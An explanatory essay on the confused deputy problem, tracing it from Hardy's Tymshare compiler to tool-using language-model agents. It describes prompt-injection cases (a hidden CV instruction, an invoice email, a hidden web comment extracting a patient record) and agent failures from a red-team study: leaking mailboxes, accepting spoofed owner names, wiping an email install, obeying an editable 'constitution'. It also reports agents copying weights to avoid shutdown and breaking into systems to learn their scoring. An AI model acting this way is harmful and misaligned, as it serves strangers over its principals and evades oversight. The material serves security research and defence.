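# The confused deputy problem in language-model agents

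## What is a confused deputy?

A confused deputy is a computer program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has no right to that authority. Someone makes an ordinary request, and the program carries it out using a permission the requester lacks. This can happen without a stolen password, a break-in, or a bug in the usual sense. The program is a "deputy" in the everyday sense because it acts for others and holds powers they may not have.

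The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about a computing company that had lost a billing file roughly eleven years earlier. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, count cross-site request forgery among the common forms of the problem. In this attack, a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the browser attaches the visitor's login.

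### The billing file at Tymshare

The company was Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its operating system protected files much as Unix does. Hardy calls his account "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Customers ran it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT, where FORT was the compiler's file name. They could also name a file to receive optional debugging output.

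Hardy and his colleagues wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler collect statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. They fixed that name in the compiler's own code. Ordinary customers had no permission to write in SYSX, so the compiler needed a permission that its customers lacked. The staff supplied it with a mark on the compiler's file, the "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory. For FORT the home directory was SYSX, and SYSX also held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records. The loss took four steps:

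1. A customer who had come to know the name (SYSX)BILL ran the compiler and gave that name as the destination for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, with a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the home files licence and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

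Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm, and the mechanism is the same either way. The customer had no permission on BILL and never touched it directly; he only supplied a file name.

### Why checking the name does not work

It is hard to blame anyone who wrote this software. The debugging code wrote its output to the file the user had named, as it should. The operating system also applied its rule correctly, because FORT had a licence for SYSX. According to Hardy, the debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence, even though the code itself had not changed. To foresee the damage, whoever granted the licence would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it is not clear what to do.

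Hardy finds problems with three versions of the obvious repair, which is to have the compiler check the file name before using it. If the compiler refused any name that points to another directory, customers could not send output to other directories, which they have good reasons to do. It could refuse only names in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote this code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. If it refused only the name (SYSX)BILL, every other sensitive file in the directory would remain exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

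All three checks require the compiler to infer from a file's name whether the person who typed it has a right to the file, but the name does not contain that information.

Trying to fix the problem in the operating system went no better. Tymshare's rules for when a program could open a file kept growing. Each clause that permitted a new category of access opened holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke programs that had worked properly. The last time Hardy wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

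### Two masters

Explaining Hardy's diagnosis requires three terms. A *principal* is a person, organisation or program on whose behalf, and with whose authority, an action takes place. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. *Authority* is the ability to use a resource, such as the right to write to a file. A *credential* is a key, token or login that a service accepts as proof of authority.

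The customer who started the compiler gave it his authority to read his source code and write to his files. Tymshare had given it authority over SYSX. The compiler therefore served "two masters", in Hardy's phrase, and had no way to keep their authority apart. Its programmers meant it to write the statistics under Tymshare's authority and the debugging output under the customer's. But when it asked the operating system to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was relying on, so the system accepted the request if either one permitted it.

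Later writers call this *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program can use by naming a resource, without saying which of its permissions it relies on. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person walking up to it is worthy. Its example is the Unix call that opens a file, where the caller gives a file name but no credential.

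Why the choice of authority matters so much becomes clearer from an attempt to define the problem without it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems, gives four conditions. There must be a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), the right r over the object o, such that:

- U does not hold (o, r);
- D does hold it;
- U sends D a request;
- D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

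With the customer as U, the compiler as D and writing to BILL as the privilege, all four conditions hold. Read literally, they also hold for STAT. The customer is not allowed to write to STAT, the compiler is, and the compiler writes its statistics there because the customer asked it to compile something. Tymshare wanted that to happen. Deputies exist to do things that the people they serve cannot do directly, so misuse cannot be identified just by showing that the customer lacked permission and that the customer's request caused the write. The two writes differ in who chose the file. Tymshare's programmers chose STAT and the customer chose BILL, but the compiler had the same permission for both.

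Tymshare fixed the compiler's problem by adding a "switch hats" system call, which let a program select one of its two authorities before asking for a file. With the customer's authority selected, a request to open BILL would fail, as it should. But Hardy objected that some of the company's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and he saw no obvious way to extend the call to authorities unrelated to files. The changes also spread through the system instead of staying in one place.

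Hardy then leaves the reader to show, as an exercise, that access lists do not solve the problem either. An *access list*, or access control list, is attached to a resource and names the principals who may use it. If the list for STAT names the compiler, any customer can destroy the statistics by giving STAT as the debugging file. If it names the customers instead, they can write to STAT without going through the compiler. Requiring both the compiler and the current customer to be on the list protects STAT from ordinary customers, but it also stops the compiler from recording statistics when it runs for them. Under any of these rules, the system decides from identities and a file name, and has no information about whether the name came from the customer.

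*ACLs don't* argues that access control lists (ACLs) cannot make correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed for a correct decision is lost when one party passes a message to another. At Tymshare, for example, the compiler passed the operating system the file name the customer had supplied, but not the limits of the customer's authority.

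### Would a narrower licence have helped?

A sceptic might answer that the licence was too broad, because the compiler needed to write to one file but received permission for a whole directory. Such a licence breaks the principle of *least privilege*, under which each program gets only the authority its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder made this one of their eight design principles for protection mechanisms, mainly because it limits the damage an accident or error can do. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, had already credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

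The sceptic is right that a licence covering STAT alone would have protected the billing records in BILL. But a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler would have overwritten its own statistics. Hardy reminds anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Least privilege limits what a confused deputy can damage, but it does not determine which authority the deputy should use for each request. The deputy always keeps some authority that its callers lack, because it would be useless as a deputy otherwise.

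Many retellings of the story obscure this distinction. In Miller and colleagues' version, the compiler itself keeps the billing records, so it needs to write to BILL and narrowing its permissions could not protect the file. In Hardy's original, the compiler had no reason to write to BILL. The accident therefore combined an overly broad grant of permissions with the confused deputy problem itself, which is that the compiler could not specify whose authority it was acting on.

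### Naming a file and being allowed to write it

Hardy's remedy is the *capability*: an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder had described it as an unforgeable ticket, which proves that whoever presents it may have access to the object named on it. (The word does not here mean what a system is able to do.)

If the Tymshare compiler used capabilities, the staff who install it would give it a capability to the statistics file, which it would use to record statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would include a capability to the output file with the request, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. The compiler would never handle a file name, and no one would have to look up whether the write is allowed, because holding the capability is the permission to write.

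The customer who wants to overwrite BILL now has no capability to it that he could pass to the compiler. He may know the name (SYSX)BILL, but the compiler can no longer write to a file given only its name. STAT is protected in the same way. Capabilities also handle the cases that the name checks got wrong. Somebody with legitimate access to a file in SYSX holds a capability to it and can pass that capability to the compiler, and adding a sensitive file to the directory requires no change to the compiler.

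Rajani and colleagues contrast capabilities with access lists. Under access control, a token stands for the current principal, and the system associates that principal with a list of rights, whereas in a capability system the token is itself the right. The compiler therefore no longer needs the hat-switching call, which made it pick an authority and then name a file separately. With a capability, naming the file also picks the authority.

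Ordinary machines have something close to this. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, rebuild the example with Unix file descriptors, the handles that a program receives when it opens a file. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler. The launcher has little authority, so it fails if it tries to open the billing file, before the compiler is involved. A process cannot guess a working descriptor, because it must inherit one or receive one from another process.

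Hardy reports that the capability-based systems he and his colleagues built performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, although they had feared that capabilities would fill most of the machine's storage. He gives no measurements, and he was an architect of a commercial capability system, so this claim carries less weight than his argument about the compiler, which readers can check step by step. However, Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop attacks like the one on the compiler but cannot stop every confused deputy attack.

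### Agents, tool calls and indirect prompt injection

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, so that the text it produces causes actions. It works for an *operator*, the party that deploys and configures it, and for a *user*, the party that gives it tasks. The model acts by writing a *tool call*, which specifies a function such as "send email" and its arguments. Software around the model then runs the function, often with the operator's or the user's credentials. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that anyone who can get text in front of the model can influence its tool calls. In *indirect prompt injection*, an outsider does this by placing instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's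 system that uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If that system also had a tool for booking interviews, the hidden sentence could put an appointment in the recruiter's calendar, using a login that the applicant doesn't have.

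## In what sense is a language-model agent a confused deputy?

Researchers broadly agree that the hidden sentence in the CV misdirects the recruiter's system much as a file name misdirected Hardy's compiler. They disagree about whose request the agent is carrying out when this happens, and the answer affects which remedies can work.

### The condition in symbols

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, record permissions in a graph R. The pair (x, y) is in R if x has permission to access or influence y. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses a target resource to fulfil the request of an authenticated user (one whose identity the system has verified), and

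(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

Siu and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a confused deputy when a user's request causes it to use a permission that it has and the user lacks. In their example, an employee logs in and asks the company's assistant for everyone's salary. The employee may not read the HR database, but the assistant may, because it also does administrative work. If the assistant runs the query, the employee gets the salaries. In their view, the agent's mistake is using its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

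This simple condition also covers work that deputies exist to do, as the compiler's statistics file showed. *Proof-of-Continuity* therefore refines it using what the requester may *cause*. For example, a shop's customer cannot move money between banks but may cause a payment gateway to do it. Let C₀ be the set of pairs (o, r) such that the requester is entitled to cause operation o on target r, directly or through someone else. A deputy is confused when a request picks r, the deputy performs o on r because of that request, and (o, r) ∉ C₀. The gateway's transfer is legitimate because it is in C₀. The compiler's write to its statistics file does not meet the condition either, because the compiler's customer did not pick that file.

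### An inbox of invoices

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues work through a case about invoices in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of 89 sources. A simplified version is the running example here.

A company deploys an assistant that can read its invoice inbox and pay its suppliers. The company is the operator, and its bookkeeper is the user. The bookkeeper has the right to make payments from the company's account, including to new recipients. A stranger posing as a regular supplier emails the inbox, claiming to have changed banks and asking for payment to a new account.

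| What happens | Who or what acts | Authority involved |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices | Bookkeeper | May pay from the company's account |
| The assistant opens the inbox | Software around the model, with the company's mail login | May read every message |
| The email joins the text that the model reads | Stranger | May send the company mail, but has no right to its money |
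| The model writes a payment call containing the new account number | Model | Holds no credential, but its output sets the arguments |
| The software runs the call | Software, with the company's payment credential | May pay any account |
| The transfer goes through | Bank | Checks that the credential belongs to the company |

The condition holds if the stranger counts as the requester, because the stranger has no right to the company's money, the assistant can pay it out, and the email caused the payment. It fails if the requester is the bookkeeper, who is authorized to make payments. Surapani and colleagues describe this situation as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority.

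A case unlike the salary one could arise in the same office. Suppose a warehouse clerk, who may submit invoices but not pay them, logs in and asks the assistant to pay one. Nobody has planted any text. The clerk makes the request openly and lacks the permission that the assistant uses to pay the invoice.

A check that looks up the user's permissions before each payment would stop the clerk but not the stranger, because in the stranger's case the user is the bookkeeper, who is allowed to pay. *The Stochastic Deputy* measures this gap on a service that stores data for many customers. The model's tool took a customer's identifier as an argument, and the service correctly checked that the caller's credential covered that customer. In 41 trials that gave the model a plausible pretext, the model requested data outside its task 26 times, and the service returned the data every time. The check therefore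 limits an attacker to the customers the credential covers, which is a tight limit if the user manages one customer but a weak one if the user manages hundreds.

### Which cases deserve the name?

Siu and colleagues use the name "confused deputy" only for the salary case. They class the stranger's email as indirect prompt injection, which in their framework requires both that an instruction from an unauthenticated source led to the action and that the action does not serve the user's task. They include the second requirement so that an agent can follow a recipe from a website, since baking at 350°F serves the user's cooking task even though a stranger wrote the instruction.

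The invoice email falls between these two definitions because paying an invoice does serve the task of paying invoices. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which text in a recipe tells a cooking assistant which payment method to use when it orders ingredients. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user may choose the payment method. Their formula gives a different result. It requires that the action serve the task, and also that either each instruction came from an authenticated source *or* the action serves the task. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the source of an instruction can never change the result.

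The formula has no rule about who may choose the account. One other clause restricts which sources may send information to which destinations, so it might catch the payment. But the payment service needs the invoice amount, which comes from the same email as the account number, and the clause doesn't distinguish between the two.

Alan Karp prefers a definition based on who chooses the resource: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He gave it on a mailing list for capability researchers, in a thread that Miller (2026) opened as *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, while objecting to a common belief that the deputy has a bug, such as a failure to clean up its input. By his standard, even an agent with far too many permissions becomes a confused deputy only when someone else chooses the resource it uses them on.

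The salary query and the invoice email both fit Karp's wording. The payment gateway also fits, because it uses its own permissions on an account that a customer names. The definition therefore also needs to require that the requester was not entitled to cause the action.

*Silent Egress* (2026), which studies web pages that induce agents to leak data, proposes another distinction. In its account, the ambiguity in a traditional confused deputy is which principal it serves, whereas for an agent it is what the principal intended. This fits the invoice email well, since the bookkeeper did ask for payments and might well want them sent to a supplier's new bank. It fits an email that demands a copy of the whole inbox less well, because no reading of the bookkeeper's request includes that, and the agent can obey only by treating the sender as someone entitled to give orders.

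Sources also differ on which part of the system is the deputy. In *The Stochastic Deputy* it is the model. For the security company Quarkslab it is the tool that the model calls, and prompt injection is only one way to reach it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies the term to the runtime, the software that receives the model's tool calls and executes them. ("Capability" in that title means a tool the agent may call, not an unforgeable reference.) According to Mellafe Zuvic, the runtime becomes a confused deputy if it checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right format. Those checks would not stop a payment to an attacker's account, because its number has the same format as a supplier's.

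I would not try to settle this by definition. The model has no credential and the runtime does not choose the payee, so the company loses money only through their combined actions.

 

### How an agent differs from Hardy's compiler

The compiler's code always kept the customer's file name separate from Tymshare's, so a system call for switching between the two parties' authority was enough to let its programmers mark each write with the right one.

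A language model reads the operator's instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text. The operator can add a warning not to obey emails, but the warning is more text in the same sequence. Training can make the model more likely to follow the warning, but the input format doesn't guarantee that it will. Even an agent that could switch between two separate credentials would lack a reliable record of who asked for what.

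An outsider also needs to supply much less to misdirect an agent. At Tymshare the customer had to know the name (SYSX)BILL. According to *Silent Egress*, an attacker can steer an agent's network requests with ordinary language, without knowing the format of any request. The attacker may not even have to name a resource. Suppose the stranger's email says that a genuine invoice has been withdrawn, and the assistant skips it and pays the next one. Every account involved is legitimate, and the stranger supplied none of them.

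Rajani and colleagues described this possibility for ordinary programs in 2016, using a small formal language. As *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) explains, they distinguish attacks in which the adversary controls a value that the deputy writes from attacks in which the adversary controls a condition that determines which privileged write happens. They call the second kind implicit designation, and capabilities do not stop it. A programmer can find and inspect the conditions in a short program, but in a model every word of the email may affect every later output.

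The choice is also probabilistic. The same inbox and request may produce a correct payment on one run and a wrong one on the next, so testing can bound the failure rate but cannot rule out failure. If an assistant resists 1,000 test emails in a row, a 95 per cent confidence bound still allows a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. That bound assumes that real attacks resemble the test emails, and attackers have good reason to write different ones.

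Finally, the compiler served two masters, while an agent may deal with an operator, a user, other agents and anyone who can send it text. In the original version of the invoice case, the user asks only for a summary of the inbox. The assistant passes the email's demand for payment to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that a stranger's text started the chain or that the user never authorized a payment.

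Establishing that fact is difficult even for someone who can inspect the whole system. The formal definition in *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) distinguishes the request that caused an effect from the chain of requests to which the enforcement system attributes it. The two are easy to match for a compiler. For a language model, Siu and colleagues consider it an open research problem to identify which inputs acted as instructions, and they regard current methods as coarse approximations.

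### The "inherently confusable deputy"

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that these differences should change how engineers think about prompt injection. Many engineers compare it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries properly fix that flaw by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

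He argues that no equivalent exists for current language models, because they do not handle instructions and data separately. A model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text so far. Developers can detect suspicious content, train models to prioritize certain instructions, or mark which passages are data, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

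He therefore suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". He says engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on this one. They should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call, and should limit the system's actions with safeguards that do not depend on a model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

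This argument about models is persuasive but not a proof. A perfect filter is hard to build because instructions and data share a single channel, and good test results do not prove that a model is secure because its choices are probabilistic. David C cautiously concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. His argument concerns current models and leaves open whether a different design could keep instructions and data apart.

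It holds less well for whole systems, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) identifies as the proper object of security analysis. Quarkslab made a similar point with a demonstration medical assistant, which had a tool that fetched a patient's history by patient number. A logged-in patient could get someone else's record by asking for it. Quarkslab then instructed the model to access only the current patient's records, and the direct request failed. But a web page with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's history "for the study" still extracted the record.

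Quarkslab fixed the tool by making it compare the requested patient number with the one in the login session. The same hidden comment then failed, even with the original weak instructions. The test used one small model from 2024 in an application built for it, and Quarkslab reports no repeated trials. These limits matter little for the fix, because the comparison gives the same result whatever the model writes.

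Mellafe Zuvic ran a test much closer to the invoice example. He hard-coded a model's output as a call that changes a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, executed the call by default. He then sent the same call through his own tool, ScopeGate, which uses *per-call authorization*, meaning that it checks each tool call and its actual arguments outside the model before the call runs. ScopeGate refused the call because the account was not on the operator's approved list.

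ScopeGate blocked all 48 deliberately malformed or disguised calls, and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was told why each call was refused. Its creator ran these tests himself, with simulated payments. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", but he corrected the comparison and ScopeGate now rejects that input every time. Training a model against a particular malicious email does not guarantee that the model will resist that email every time.

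Some confused-deputy flaws can be fixed at the system level, but only if something other than the model can determine the right answer. For example, a login session identifies the patient, and an approved list identifies the suppliers. The protected information must also stay out of the agent's reach. *The Stochastic Deputy* tested a tool with the customer identifier removed. Agents could not use the tool to request another customer's data, but in 12 of 56 trials they got around the interface by forging a writable record of their own scope.

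The invoice assistant shows the limits of the cure. An approved list blocks the stranger's new account, but it also blocks a real supplier that has changed banks until someone updates the list. If the company lets the model update it from emails, the stranger can get the new account added by email, and Mellafe Zuvic excludes any such arrangement as circular. The list also does not prevent the assistant from paying an approved supplier for an invoice the supplier never sent. He describes the result as containment rather than a cure, since the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

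The recruiter's system is even harder to protect. A check could stop the model from booking interviews, but the score it gives a candidate is a judgement about the CV, and a list of permissions can't determine whether the score is correct. David C's claim is strongest for systems like this, whose purpose is to let untrusted text influence a decision.

His contrast also makes the classical problem look somewhat easier to fix than it is. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack in their formal language, but these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. To get the same guarantee for more realistic programs, they had to track *provenance*, a record of which party or source each piece of data came from. In the capability community's thread *Confused deputy*, one contributor notes that a deputy is safe if it designates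 resources only by capabilities, but that many normal deputies do not meet this condition, although most of them are safe anyway. The classical flaw is fixable in the sense that a programmer can reason about a particular deputy and make it safe, which a programmer cannot do when the deputy is a language model.

### Agents that overstep unprompted

An agent can exceed its authority without being a confused deputy. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that is asked only for recipe suggestions but checks the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. The assistant has permission to read the records, and no one asked it to. They also describe an assistant that copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server to avoid shutdown. Neither assistant is a confused deputy, because no requester who lacks authority gains from the assistant's authority.

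In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident falls outside the confused deputy problem. METR, a research organisation that investigated it, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. On that account, the aim arose from the agents' own pursuit of their task. They also had no authority over Hugging Face's systems and had to break in, whereas a confused deputy misuses permission it already holds.

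The line between task drift and a confused deputy is less sharp in everyday cases. Siu and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is ordering ingredients and adds a new skillet to the basket because the recipe recommends a particular brand. They call this task drift because no outside source commanded the purchase. But under their working definition, an input is an instruction if it caused the action, and the recommendation caused the purchase. If the website's owner wrote the recommendation to sell pans to people's assistants, the assistant starts to look like a confused deputy. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats an input as either an instruction or not, while influence comes in degrees.

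The cause affects which safeguards help. A limit on what the invoice assistant can pay works regardless of why the model wrote the call, and Mellafe Zuvic makes the same point about models tampered with during training. A record of where each instruction came from would help against the stranger's email, but not against an assistant that decided on its own to pay every invoice a month early to clear its queue.

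## How have agents ended up acting for the wrong party?

The invoice assistant is an invented case. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives the most detailed account of real agents serving people they did not work for. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, chat access and control of a computer. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

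### Six agents and their owners

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging channels, stored memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run any shell command, and some also had administrator rights. The agents could edit every file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People wrote to the agents by email or on Discord, a chat platform.

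Each agent had an *owner*, who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions. The owner was therefore both its operator and its user, and the researchers called everyone else a non-owner. OpenClaw names the owner in its instructions to the model, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the model cannot verify that a message comes from that person.

### What the agents did for other people

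One researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to list directories, create and move files, and show her what files contained, though their owner had not agreed to any of this. The agents did most of it, even when a request had no apparent purpose and did not benefit the owner. When a different researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with the owner, Doug refused as a precaution but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

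The researcher who had asked for the meeting also told Ash that he was short of time, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails with their senders and subject lines. Most of the emails had nothing to do with the researcher. When he asked for the text, Ash sent him nine emails between other people. Ash had the right to read the mailbox and the researcher did not, just as with the HR database in the salary query.

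Jarvis managed a fictional owner's mailbox. The researchers had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in it. Jarvis refused a non-owner's direct request for the Social Security number, but when he asked for the whole email instead, it sent everything, including the number. The refusal depended on how he described the data, and Jarvis never established whether he was allowed to read the owner's mail.

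Some requests led agents to damage their owners' property. A researcher had emailed Ash a secret and wanted the message deleted, but Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. It proposed wiping its whole email installation and sensibly asked for confirmation first, but it asked the researcher, who had no authority to approve the wipe. The researcher confirmed, and Ash went ahead. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

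In another case, a researcher correctly complained that Ash had published his name without consent. He rejected each remedy Ash offered until it had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the chat server. Ash also stopped serving other users. It reversed its decision to leave as soon as its owner sent one message, but it had not consulted him during more than an hour of concessions.

In the case with the longest chain of authority, a researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him for the chat server, and Ash stored a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and after he added new rules, Ash removed people from the server and emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. At first Ash refused to act on the rules roughly half the time, but he reworded them until it complied. Through the document, the researcher was using Ash's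 permission to remove members. Because his text reached the model through Ash's own memory, nothing marked it as a stranger's. Ash then shared the link with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible route to that agent's permissions too.

### What counted as proof of identity

The agents had no fixed way of checking who was writing to them. Discord users can change their display names, but each account keeps a permanent ID number. A researcher whose requests the agent Ash had refused changed their display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the researcher's ID had not changed and refused again. In a new private channel, where it could not see the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the name. The researcher then had it delete its memory and configuration files, change its own name and reassign administrative access.

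Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions, so the agent can compare it with the sender's ID in every channel. They note that this works only on platforms that provide such an ID. The comparison would be safer if the software around the model made it, as with Quarkslab's check on patient numbers.

A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. To check, they messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether the owner still controlled it, and accepted the answer. A thief who had stolen the account would have given the same reply. The agents also rejected every other kind of proof offered, so a real owner who had lost his accounts could not have regained their trust.

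### Where they held firm

Researchers also recorded refusals. One researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, hiding the instructions in encoded text and in an image. He also sent fake configuration commands and tags claiming special authority. The agent refused over 14 variations of the last approach. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher presented this as a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to bypass its mail software to alter stored emails, although it had already disclosed those emails to the person asking.

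Two agents, Doug and Mira, received the same request to move a file. They ran on the same model and had the same owner, but Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira that the request fitted a suspicious pattern, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no record of this policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

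In general, the agents refused what resembled a known attack or an obvious wrong, and did what looked harmless. Shapira and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the hidden instructions, where the agent reacted to what a message asked for and ignored the authority claimed in it. Judging requests by their content makes an agent better at recognising attacks, but it does not show whose request the agent is serving. Listing recent emails is routine when the owner asks and a breach of privacy when a stranger does, even if the wording is identical. In the researchers' view, the agents had no reliable representation of whom they served and what they owed to other people, so they tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively".

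### What a study without rates can show

Shapira and colleagues argue that showing a system is robust takes a great deal of evidence, while a single counterexample is enough to show a vulnerability. They did not try to measure how often agents fail. Their argument holds for claims about what can happen. For example, one takeover through a new channel proves that a display name was enough to gain control of that agent.

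The study can't show how likely agents are to act for the wrong party. The researchers did not document every failed attempt, and several of them tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The refusals "roughly half the time" come from one researcher who kept rewriting his instructions after earlier refusals. The cases also can't be used to rank the two models. Ash appears in most of the harmful ones, but different people tested different agents with different requests. Every agent ran on OpenClaw, so the model's weaknesses can't be separated from the software's. Measuring rates would require repeating a fixed set of requests on each model.

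Open-ended studies have an advantage over fixed tests because they can find failures that nobody thought to test for. A benchmark designer, for example, would be unlikely to anticipate that an agent would adopt a constitution that a stranger could edit.

### "A single-user, personal-assistant model"

The main reply from OpenClaw's side is that the researchers used the software in a way its makers advise against. In the talk *State of the Claw*, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, recommended that a personal agent accept instructions only from its owner and that an agent in a group chat run in a sandbox. He objected to demonstrations that ignore this advice or deliberately widen an agent's privileges, and wanted security testers to disclose the configurations they used. One set of notes on the talk, *Peter Steinberger — State of the Claw*, lists *Agents of Chaos* as a target of this criticism.

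OpenClaw gave similar guidance in its documentation, which by May 2026 described a "single-user, personal-assistant model". It did not support sharing one agent among people who do not trust each other, and it advised operators to assume that everyone who can message an agent shares the agent's authority over its tools.

The researchers accept the main point, saying on their website that their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations and describing it as a homebrewed system for many agents and many users. The February preprint by Shapira and colleagues disclosed the unrestricted shell access, but its section on the set-up did not mention the recommendations. Steinberger's complaint about disclosure therefore had some basis, at least against the first version.

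His advice would have prevented much of what happened. If Ash could receive messages only from its owner, no one else could have asked it on Discord for 124 emails. But the advice does not cover everything, for three reasons.

An agent with one user still reads text from other people. OpenClaw treats who may trigger the agent and what text the model sees as separate questions. By default, according to the May guidance, it leaves quoted and forwarded text from unapproved senders in the model's input. An owner who asks for a summary of a message thread could therefore put a stranger's instructions in front of the model. OpenClaw counts prompt injection as a vulnerability in its software only if someone shows that it gets past a permission, a login or a sandbox.

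The agents' wide permissions were also closer to OpenClaw's defaults than the reply suggests. Shapira and colleagues say that they departed from those defaults by giving the agents unrestricted shell access. But in the May guidance, the default for a single trusted operator lets an agent run commands on the host computer without asking for approval, and OpenClaw calls this intentional. The default may have been different in February. This setting makes sense when the owner is the only source of instructions, but it becomes dangerous when someone else's text can steer the agent.

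OpenClaw's maintainers do not assume that an agent working for its owner always does what the owner wants. OSV (2026), a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, includes an OpenClaw advisory from May about agents changing the configuration of the software that runs them. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable function, but the maintainers still rated the flaw as high severity because the model "is not a trusted principal". Their fix lets an agent change only a few settings, such as those for its prompt and model, and rejects other changes before they take effect, even when the owner asks for them.

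OpenClaw also accepts an agent that colleagues share. The May guidance allowed this for a company team if the agent handled only business, and by September OpenClaw's *Security trust model* listed "a single operator or a mutually trusting team" as supported. But colleagues who trust each other may still have different rights. If a bookkeeper and a warehouse clerk share an agent that can pay invoices, the clerk can ask it to pay one. OpenClaw offers named roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do, but describes them as guardrails for collaboration, not a way to isolate users from each other. It describes the typical failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," and advises deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally assuming that someone can manipulate the model.

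### Instagram's recovery emails

This failure also occurred at Meta, whose AI support assistant could change the recovery email address of an Instagram account. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, an opinion post, reports that by June 2026 attackers had used the assistant to take over more than twenty thousand accounts. They asked it to attach their own email address to an account they did not own, then had a password reset sent there. The attack ran for roughly six weeks.

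Strangers made the requests, and the assistant used its own permission to change account details. Meta checked where the user appeared to be, but the attackers got around this by disguising their location. A second check was supposed to verify that the new email address belonged to the account. According to the post, Meta confirmed that this check never ran and that the assistant had behaved as designed.

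Helping people recover accounts was the assistant's job, and it had permission to take each step it took, so the attackers did not need to hide instructions or mislead the model about its task. In this respect the case resembles the clerk's open request more than the invoice email. A more capable model would probably not have prevented the attack, because nothing in the conversation could reliably show who owned the account.

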